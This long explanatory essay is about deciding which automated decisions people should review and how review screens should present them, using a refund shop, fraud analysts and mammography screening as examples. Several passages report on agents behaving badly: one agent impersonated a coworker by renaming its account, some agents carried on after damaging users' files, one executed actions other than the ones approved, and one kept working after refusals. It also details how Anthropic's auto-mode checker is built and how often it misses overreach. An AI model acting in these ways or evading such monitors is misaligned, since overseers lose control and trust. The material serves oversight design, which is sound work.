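*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest method to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Under Chow's rule, a machine should decline to answer when its chance of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If a wrong decision on a coat claim costs a shop $200 and a review costs $3, the shop should send a coat claim to a person whenever the chance of error is above 1.5%.

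That threshold is too low for the shop. Chow's rule gives a declined case a fixed cost, whatever happens to it afterwards, but the shop's reviewers let some wrong decisions through. The shop then pays for both the review and the mistake. Four quantities are enough to allow for this:

- *p* is the chance that the system's decision is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong decision takes effect.
- *q* is the reviewer's catch rate.
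- *c* is the cost of a review.

expected loss without a review = p × L

expected loss with a review = c + p × (1 − q) × L

The second figure is lower than the first, and the case is worth escalating, when:

p × L × q > c

For the coat, with L = $200, q = 0.6 and c = $3, the threshold is 3 ÷ (200 × 0.6), or 2.5%. Other losses and catch rates give different thresholds:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
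|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 55% |
| $200 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 11% |
| $1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

The last column uses the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, a $40 claim is worth reviewing only if the system is more likely to be wrong than right, in which case the shop would do better to reverse the decision automatically.

The shop should count the customer's losses in L as well as its own. If L includes only the shop's money, a wrongly refused refund looks like a gain, and the formula will never send a refusal to a reviewer. The cost of review should likewise include the harm of making a customer wait.

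Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they did this to 1% of the correct decisions they saw, at a loss of $50 each time, the threshold for the coat would rise from 2.5% to about 2.9%.

### Filling 600 places

The formula doesn't limit how many claims pass the threshold. If 900 pass on one day, the team can't review them all. The shop can rank them by expected benefit, which is p × L × q − c, and review the top 600. These three claims assume a catch rate of 60%:

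| Claim | Chance of error | Loss | Expected benefit of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1% | $900 | $2.40 |
| Coat | 3% | $200 | $0.60 |
| Mug | 10% | $40 | −$0.60 |

The decision about the mug is the most likely to be wrong, but it is the least worth checking. If some reviews take much longer than others, the shop should instead rank claims by expected benefit per minute of review.

Since the $3 already covers the reviewer's pay, every unreviewed claim with a positive benefit is a reason to hire more reviewers. If the 300 remaining claims had an average benefit of $1, the shop would gain $300 a day by adding two or three reviewers.

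Suppose the 600 top-ranked claims contain 70 of the day's 100 wrong decisions. If reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions they see, they stop 42 and miss 28. They never see the other 30, so 58 wrong decisions still take effect. Ranking cuts the cost of stopping a wrong decision to about $43, compared with $500 when 600 claims are picked at random.

The shop can use the same numbers to decide what to improve next. A perfect ranking would send all 100 wrong decisions to reviewers, who would stop 60. Perfect reviewers with the present ranking would stop 70, so in this example the shop has more to gain from helping its reviewers than from refining its scores.

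### Testing the scores

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is wrong. Among claims with a score of 3%, the system should get about three in 100 wrong. Suppose the system gives a group of coat claims a score of 1% but gets 4% of them wrong. The shop would review none of them, although a $3 review of each would prevent an average loss of $4.80.

Scores can rank claims correctly and still be badly calibrated. If every score were half the true chance of error, the riskiest coat claims would still come first, but too few would reach the threshold for human review.

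To check calibration, the shop can group past claims by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its claims that were wrong. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose 9,000 claims have an average score of 0.5% and 0.4% of them are wrong, while another 1,000 have an average score of 5% and 6.4% are wrong. The gaps are 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is only 0.23 points. But the score understates the risk by more than a fifth among the claims reviewers are most likely to see, so the shop should look at each group as well as the average.

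Alves and colleagues found calibration errors of 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points in a fraud classifier, after weighting cases by the cost of a mistake. An error of 4.8 points would make a threshold of 2.5% nearly meaningless.

A risk-coverage curve compares scores without fixing a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone, and risk is the error rate among those cases. At full coverage, the shop's risk is 1%. If the shop escalates the 600 claims that contain 70 of the 100 wrong decisions, coverage falls to 94% and risk falls to 30 ÷ 9,400, or 0.32%. Escalating 600 random claims would leave risk at about 1%. With a better score, risk falls faster as coverage shrinks, so the area under the curve is smaller.

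Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured this area for a checker that used a language model to rate a coding agent's actions from 0 to 100. Turan labelled 125 actions, deliberately including many hard ones, and judged 83 of them dangerous. The area was 0.374, which is better than the roughly 0.66 that random ratings would give, so the model's ratings were somewhat informative. But to allow no dangerous actions, the checker had to escalate nearly every safe one.

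Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers. The three agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. Either way, the chance that a decision is wrong is undefined until an organisation has settled what counts as wrong.

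### Auto mode's two-stage checker

A checker that flags anything doubtful produces many false alarms, while one that flags only obvious problems misses more of the subtle ones. Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, uses two checks in sequence. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower one runs on only a minority of them.

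| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from employees' everyday use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release a flagged action but can't catch one that the first stage missed, so adding the second stage can only increase the misses. It released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overreach that the first stage had caught.

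Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common overreach is. If ten actions in 10,000 were overreach, the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through about one more harmful action. The first stage alone would be better only if a missed action did more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, so the trade-off seems reasonable for everyday programming, but it would be harder to defend for an agent that can delete a customer database.

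The 17% comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

The checker stopped 83% of these 52 actions in March and 89% of the dangerous commands in the later experiment with 1,053 testers, but this doesn't show that it improved, because the later task was different and probably easier. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous. An agent had chosen the 52 actions while trying to help, and the checker often had to judge whether the user had given permission.

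The refund shop could use the same design. A quick check might flag 1,500 claims, and a slower model that reads the courier's record might release 900 of them. Reviewers could finish the remaining 600, but someone would still need to check the released claims occasionally.

### Cases where the reviewer is no better

Using a single catch rate for every claim hides large differences between types of claim. If a photograph is too blurred for the system to tell whether a mug is broken, a reviewer looking at it may not be able to tell either. For a missing parcel, the reviewer can check the courier's record. If reviewers catch 20% of the mistakes about photographs and 90% of those about missing parcels, a $200 photograph claim is worth reviewing only when the chance of error is above 7.5%, while a missing-parcel claim for the same amount is worth reviewing above 1.7%.

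Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate both the person's and the machine's chance of being right. In the basic version, the system gives each case to whichever is more likely to decide it correctly. With several reviewers, this creates a problem because the best one could get every case.

Alves and colleagues, mostly at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a system called DeCCaF that keeps within each analyst's workload limit. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to get the best overall result within those limits. DeCCaF can learn from records in which only one analyst decided each case, which is all that most companies would have. Some earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every past case.

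The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the suspicious ones in roughly equal numbers. In one scenario, with the cost of a missed fraud as the unit, mistakes cost the following per 100 cases:

| Who decided | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and classifier, cases assigned at random | 4.0 |
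| Analysts and classifier, earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| Analysts and classifier, DeCCaF | 3.4 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios. In one scenario, it did not clearly beat random assignment. In the two scenarios where false alarms cost the least, its ranking of how likely the analysts were to be right was no better than chance. The analysts were simulated and their errors followed a formula, so real people may be harder to predict.

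A team of five may get much of the benefit from a separate catch rate for each type of claim, without modeling every reviewer. It would need enough checked examples of each type to estimate those rates.

### When each review makes the next one worse

A daily limit on reviews does not account for changes in a reviewer's catch rate during a shift. If the rate falls from 60% to 30%, the review threshold for the coat doubles from 2.5% to 5%, so a claim worth reviewing in the morning may not be worth reviewing in the afternoon.

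Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built this effect into a system called FALCON. It keeps count of the cases it has sent to a person and considers that count, as well as the new case, when it decides whether to send another. Their simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up and then decline along a curve:

accuracy after n cases = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

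Here *peak* is the reviewer's best accuracy, *base* is the level to which it eventually falls, *m* is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. For images of colon tissue, the middle values of the ranges that Zhang and colleagues used are a peak of 95%, a base of 65%, an *m* of 37.5 cases and a *k* of 0.075. A reviewer with these values is right about 89% of the time after 20 cases and 66% after 80.

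On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over different divisions of work between person and machine. When reviewers tired quickly, its lead on one set grew to between four and five points. When they stayed alert, dividing the work brought little benefit over giving it all to either the person or the machine.

The study used only simulated reviewers. Its closest link to real work is a published curve from mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still beat the other methods when its reviewers' recall fell at that rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every case as equally tiring, and their reviewers recover only between sessions. A shop can apply the general idea without the algorithm by giving reviewers the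 highest-ranked claims before they tire.

Turan used a simpler curve to ask whether escalating more cases can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Turan applied this curve to the 125 coding-agent actions and varied the share that the checker escalated.

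| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything did worse because harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention. Once fatigue has begun, one more harmless review lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by two percentage points. If 20 dangerous actions are still to come, that review reduces the expected number caught by up to 0.4. Beyond a certain point, the checker does less damage by letting a few dangerous actions through than by tiring the reviewer further.

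Turan's result follows from a fatigue curve that was assumed, not measured in people, so it can't establish that a real team would be safer escalating 64% of cases than all of them. Turan's simulated reviewer begins by catching every dangerous action, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, compared with 1% of the shop's decisions. The simulation gives the shop no figure to copy, but it does give it a reason to record how its reviewers' catch rate changes over a shift.

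### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

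The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI support reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. That is about 1.1 readings per woman, if every woman in the comparison group had exactly two. AI-supported screening also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, without a significant increase in false positives. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller difference in cancer detection, which was not statistically significant.

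Finding more cancers doesn't establish that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. The trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore counted interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a woman's screening has found nothing and before her next round, or within two years if she has no further round. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is about 82 women with AI support and 93 without.

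The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was at least acceptably close to the usual method, and it was. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the clinics could save a lot of reading without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that they missed fewer.

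The risk score may not account for all of the trial's good results. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, where several of the researchers work. The trial can't separate the effect of those marks from the effect of choosing which women got a second reader.

A radiologist also read every examination, however low its score. The trial tested whether software can choose which examinations get a second reading, whereas the shop wants software to choose which refunds a person reviews at all. If the score wrongly marks a mammogram as low risk, the radiologist may still notice the tumour, but nobody would check a refund that was wrongly marked the same way.

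Data from Norway suggest that such a score can miss many cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* analyzed past examinations and found that the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the share for interval cancers barely changed, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers grow after the examination, so no score could have identified them all. But a developer who tested the update only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have seen the improvement and missed the low figure for interval cancers.

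### Why scores need fixed triggers and random checks

A confidence score is least useful when the system is confidently wrong. If the courier's data feed marks every parcel as delivered, the system may refuse hundreds of valid claims and rate each refusal as unlikely to be an error. A score based on past mistakes may also miss a new kind of fraud, because the records contain nothing like it.

Agents often fail to notice that a task has gone wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but an agent or a tool raised a problem in only 31%. A system that escalates only when an agent reports a problem would therefore have sent fewer than a third of these runs to a person. Half of the original mistakes occurred within the first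 18% of the run. A language model did the annotation. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes and recover.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, a question over the company's chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the rest of the run waiting for a reply. A rule requiring approval for any change to a user account would have brought in a person before the agent renamed its account, regardless of how confident the agent was.

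The shop needs fixed triggers of this kind for actions that can cause rare but serious harm, such as paying a different card. It also needs them for missing data, because a score calculated without the courier's record may look normal.

The score should not depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its checker judges an action, so that the agent's arguments can't influence the judgment. When Anthropic left in those messages and the results from the agent's tools, the checker did worse on overreach.

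Reviewing a random sample of the claims that reviewers would not otherwise see can reveal mistakes that neither a rule nor a score anticipates. If reviewers see only claims with high scores, the shop never learns which low-scoring decisions were wrong, and it will train the next version of the score on records that omit those errors.

Random assignment also makes it possible to compare reviewers fairly. Alves and colleagues point out that a system might send the hardest cases to the best analyst, making that analyst's results look worse than a colleague's. They suggest occasionally giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide new data for the models.

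The shop could divide its 600 places like this:

| How the shop selects the claim | Places a day |
|---|---|
| Fixed triggers: refusals that need judgement, a different card, a repeated order or an unlisted action | 100 |
| Highest expected benefit | 450 |
| Random choice from the remaining claims | 50 |

The 450 review places previously went to claims above $100 and customers above their personal limit. Many of those claims will still rank highly because a mistake about them is expensive. To pay the others without review, the shop would have to raise the limits in its payment system, but those limits protect it when the score is wrong. So it should test the change on past claims first and keep a firm ceiling, perhaps $250, above which every payment needs a reviewer.

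Filling some review places at random means that reviewers stop fewer mistakes. Suppose one in 40 of the claims that would otherwise fill those places is wrong. Reviewers would stop about three of those mistakes every four days, compared with about one every ten days among 50 random claims. The shop therefore stops roughly two fewer mistakes every three days in order to learn about the claims that its score ranks as safe.

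## Deciding what the reviewer sees

Reviewers have three minutes for each of the day's 600 escalated claims, and only the information the shop puts on their screens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the summaries agents write of their own work, cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. The shop can't assume reviewers will read everything, so it has to choose what they read first.

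### Two requests for the same coat

Suppose the customer whose $180 coat never arrived also bought a $40 scarf in the same order. She writes, "The coat hasn't come. Please refund it. The scarf is fine." The agent picks a function that refunds whole orders, and the reviewer sees this:

> The agent wants to run refund_order on order 4417. Reason: parcel lost, customer eligible. Approve or reject?

Nothing in the request is false, but a reviewer who approves it pays $220 for a $180 coat. A better request would look like this:

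| What the reviewer needs | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "The coat hasn't come. Please refund it. The scarf is fine." |
| Exact action | Pay $220 to the card that paid for order 4417 |
| Effect | Refunds the coat ($180) and the scarf ($40); the customer keeps the scarf |
| Relevant history | Courier last scanned the coat on 2 November and delivered the scarf on 3 November; one earlier refund, $25 in October |
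| Can the shop undo it? | Yes, until payments leave for the bank at 6 p.m.; after that, only if the customer pays it back |
| What is unknown | The courier hasn't answered the shop's enquiry about the coat |
| Choices | Pay $220; pay $180 for the coat only; refuse; ask the customer or the courier; send to a team leader |

The screen shows the customer's own words because a paraphrase such as "customer wants refund" would leave out the sentence about the scarf. The amount and the card come from the payment system, since the agent's description of a payment may not match the payment it has prepared. The history omits the agent's other steps because they would make the two delivery records hard to find.

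A reviewer should also know whether she can undo an action after approving it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show this, along with how to undo the action, and give a stronger warning if she can't. Otherwise, a request to delete a file that has a backup looks the same as a request to delete the only copy.

Missing information needs its own line because a reviewer may take a blank to mean that nothing is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several ways of summarising an agent's web research for the person checking it. One participant preferred the design that listed what the agent had failed to find, because the others suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

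If the only choices are "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who notices the scarf has to refuse a payment the customer is mostly owed. Four of the twelve people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, a coding agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with those refusals. The researchers suggest separate options for forbidding one action and forbidding a whole approach. In the shop, "don't pay this card" would let the agent propose another way to refund the customer, while "don't refund this claim" would rule out any refund for the claim.

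Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that a request should include a question the reviewer can answer in one line and the reason the software couldn't decide alone. The advice comes from a system Jarmak runs and isn't backed by measurements of whether it saves reviewers' attention. For the coat, the question is how much to refund, and the reason is that the amount exceeds $100.

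### Commands without effects

The poor request names a function and leaves the reviewer to work out what it does. Coding agents often ask for approval in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of the reports, part of the cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

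In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues think frequent prompts that tell people little encourage them to allow everything.

The reports illustrate why users need to see an effect before it becomes permanent. In 40% of the cases where the researchers knew whether the user could recover, the loss was permanent. In 68% of the cases where they knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. The reports came mainly from GitHub issues, forums and social media, so we can't tell from them how often agents damage files.

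Software often can't predict a command's effects from its text. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that lets the command run but holds back its changes until the user has reviewed them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still held back, so the user could reject them. Holding back changes doesn't help when reading a file causes the harm, as with a password, so the system prompts the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

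The shop can do something similar by having its payment system calculate a refund without sending it. The reviewer's screen then shows the result, $220 for two items, instead of the function's name.

In August 2020, Citibank sent almost $900 million by mistake after three people misunderstood the same screen. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. The trial judgment, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), describes how staff entered the payment as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, intending to divert the principal to an internal account. This required setting three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund", but they set only the first, so the principal went to the lenders.

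One employee entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it, all believing that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show how much. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning was consistent with a correct payment. The trader at Citibank's parent company who dismissed 711 warnings in 2022 had a different problem, which was too many messages to read. Some lenders kept about $500 million from the 2020 payment until an appeals court ruled against them in 2022.

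Adding reviewers does little if they all depend on the same misleading screen. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one bad payment in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad payment in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the screen misleads them all in the same way, one in ten still does. Citibank's third approver would have been more useful with a different screen, such as one showing the total leaving the bank next to the interest due.

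### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the interface affects reviewers' decisions, using scenarios like their invoice case, in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each, and each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and the rest were legitimate.

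- The *plain prompt* briefly described the next action.
- The *detailed prompt* added the exact settings, such as the file and the recipient.
- The *log* added the user's original instruction and a full record of the agent's actions in order of time.
- The *ledger*, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result. Just above the buttons, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the events behind that statement, but had to judge for herself whether the action broke the instruction.

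| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

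Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising the same information better is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People using the ledger were probably also faster, by about five seconds a decision.

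The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram might work better.

The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. With only 20 people per interface, a few unusually careful participants could change the results. Reviewing requests when half of them are bad is also very different from reviewing them when one in 100 is.

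That last difference matters because the ledger's users also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Suppose the shop replaced a plain prompt with a ledger and its reviewers behaved like the volunteers. If 60 of the day's 600 escalated decisions were wrong, the reviewers would stop about 18 more of them but overturn about 32 more correct ones. If each wrong decision costs $200 and each overturned correct one costs $50, the shop would save $3,700 and lose about $1,600. If only six of the 600 were wrong, the shop would save $370 and lose about $1,700.

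Legitimate approvals fell by only seven requests out of 120, so the drop may be due to chance. The calculation is still a reason for the shop to measure both kinds of mistake before deciding that a new screen is better.

### Leaving out the agent's argument

The ledger's facts come from a program that records the agent's actions, not from the agent's own description of them. Anthropic likewise shows auto mode's checker the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's justifications, so the agent can't persuade the checker that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The checker also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could put instructions in them.

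As a result, the checker can't always tell where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against hidden instructions. A version of the checker that saw even less information, only the agent's actions, caught the most overreach but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

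A refund reviewer needs more information, including the courier's record to decide whether the coat is missing and the customer's message, even though a dishonest customer may have written it to mislead. The shop can show both and label where each fact came from. If the agent proposes refunding an order number that appears in neither the customer's message nor the shop's records, the reviewer can see that something is wrong. The shop can hide the agent's argument behind a button until she has looked at the evidence.

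These labels are less reliable when the record behind them is incomplete. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor an incomplete record, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 86% when the record was complete. The screen should therefore show when part of the record is missing.

### When an explanation helps

Designers often explain a system's recommendation in the hope that people will notice when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). An AI about as accurate as the participants helped them either judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the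 answer.

People and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy tended to rise when the AI was right and fall when it was wrong.

Earlier studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. If an explanation only makes people agree with such an AI more often, their scores will rise even if they never learn to spot its mistakes.

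Showing the reviewer evidence on both sides may help. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted either the words that supported the AI's answer or the words that supported each of the two possible answers. People who saw evidence for both answers were less inclined to follow wrong advice, although they were not more accurate overall. In the coat case, the reviewer should see that the courier has no delivery scan and, if the customer reported another missing parcel last month, should see that too.

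*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that explanations so often fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. According to Jarmak's summary of the paper's five experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when checking became easier or mistakes had greater consequences.

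If one claim in 100 contains an error and each check takes two minutes, a reviewer spends three hours and 20 minutes for every error she finds, even if she misses none. If a link to the right line of the courier's record cuts each check to ten seconds, she spends about 17 minutes. A paragraph explaining why the claim "appears genuine" saves her no time, because she still has to open the record to test it.

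Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such measures, including one that asked people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. According to Jarmak, the measures reduced overreliance among the 199 participants but didn't eliminate it, while explanations didn't reduce it. People disliked the most effective versions most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

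If deciding first added a minute to every review, the shop's team could handle 450 claims a day instead of 600. The shop should therefore reserve this step for expensive or irreversible decisions, where catching one more mistake is worth losing several reviews. It should also expect complaints. Jarmak warns that a company that judges such a measure only by user satisfaction will tend to remove the feature that makes it work.

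Making answers easier to check can also give reviewers false confidence. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a screen that listed a task's requirements and marked each as met, unknown or contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers from a web agent, four with this screen and four with a basic one.

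| | Basic screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. People found errors faster, but when they missed one they were more confident that the answer was right. The study had twelve participants, so these estimates are rough.

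Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the confidence. They had based those marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green mark. Similarly, a participant in their first study believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping basket, when the agent had added only two.

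A sensible-looking process can also mislead people. In the team's second study, people recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is weak, but people who accepted wrong answers often said the steps seemed reasonable. A refund agent could take the logical steps of reading the claim, looking up a purchase and applying the returns policy, but look up the wrong purchase.

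### What runs must be what the reviewer approved

Suppose the reviewer correctly chooses to refund only the coat, but a fault makes the agent send $220 anyway. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which a coding agent's program executes a different action from the one the user approved. Jarmak found a related fault in a personal approval queue. The software did not properly check how it assembled commands, which made it less certain that the command that ran matched the proposal a person had reviewed.

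EU law deals with this problem in online payments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*, which has applied since September 2019, a payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid, so a criminal who intercepts the code for a €50 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €5,000 to someone else.

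The shop can protect its refunds in the same way:

1. The payment system prepares the refund and fixes its details, including the amount, the card, the order and the items.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of those details, a short code that changes if any of them changes.
3. The screen shows the reviewer the same details, and the system stores the fingerprint with her approval.
4. Immediately before paying, the system calculates the fingerprint again. It pays only if the two match and nobody has already used the approval. Otherwise the claim goes back to the reviewer.

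If the reviewer changes a refund from $220 to $180, the system prepares a new refund and shows it to her before issuing it. Otherwise, she might approve the corrected amount without noticing that the system had also changed the card being refunded.

The shop should also record the facts an approval depends on, such as the missing delivery scan, and check them again before paying. If the courier finds the coat and delivers it an hour after the reviewer approves the refund, the amount and payee still match her approval, but the reason for the refund no longer applies.

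If a reviewer approves 50 refunds at once, her approval should tie each amount to its customer. The EU rule lets a payer approve several payments together by their total and their payees, but a fault could give one customer's $90 to another customer in the same batch without changing the total or the list of payees.

An approval can also cover more than the reviewer saw. Zhong and colleagues show an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a long script that would replace one word in one file. The user could also turn off future approval requests for "sed -i", a command that can edit any file the agent can reach. A refund screen should keep approval of one payment separate from permission for future payments, and that permission belongs in the policy boundary.

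### When only refusing needs a reason

Suppose the shop's reviewers can approve a claim with one click but must write a reason to reject it. The reason is useful to the customer and to an auditor, but requiring it makes approval the easier choice whenever a reviewer is unsure.

If each reason takes 45 seconds to write, a reviewer who rejects eight claims in an hour spends six minutes on reasons, enough time to review two more claims. A manager who compares reviewers by the number of claims they finish will rank the one who rejects the most as the slowest. The shop might conclude from its high approval rate that the system rarely makes mistakes, even though the form discouraged reviewers from recording them.

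One decision can deliberately be made to take more effort than the other. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's consent to decline an investigation in the highest-risk group, but not to order one. A county might reasonably choose this because a missed case could leave a child in danger. The extra step belongs on whichever decision would do more harm if it were wrong, such as approving a refund to a new card, because the shop may never recover the money, or stopping a disability payment.

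When wrongly paying and wrongly refusing are about equally bad, the shop should require the same effort for both decisions. A short list of reasons to choose from would be enough, such as "no delivery scan" for paying and "customer signed for it" for refusing. The screen should not select an answer in advance, and pressing Enter should not approve the payment.

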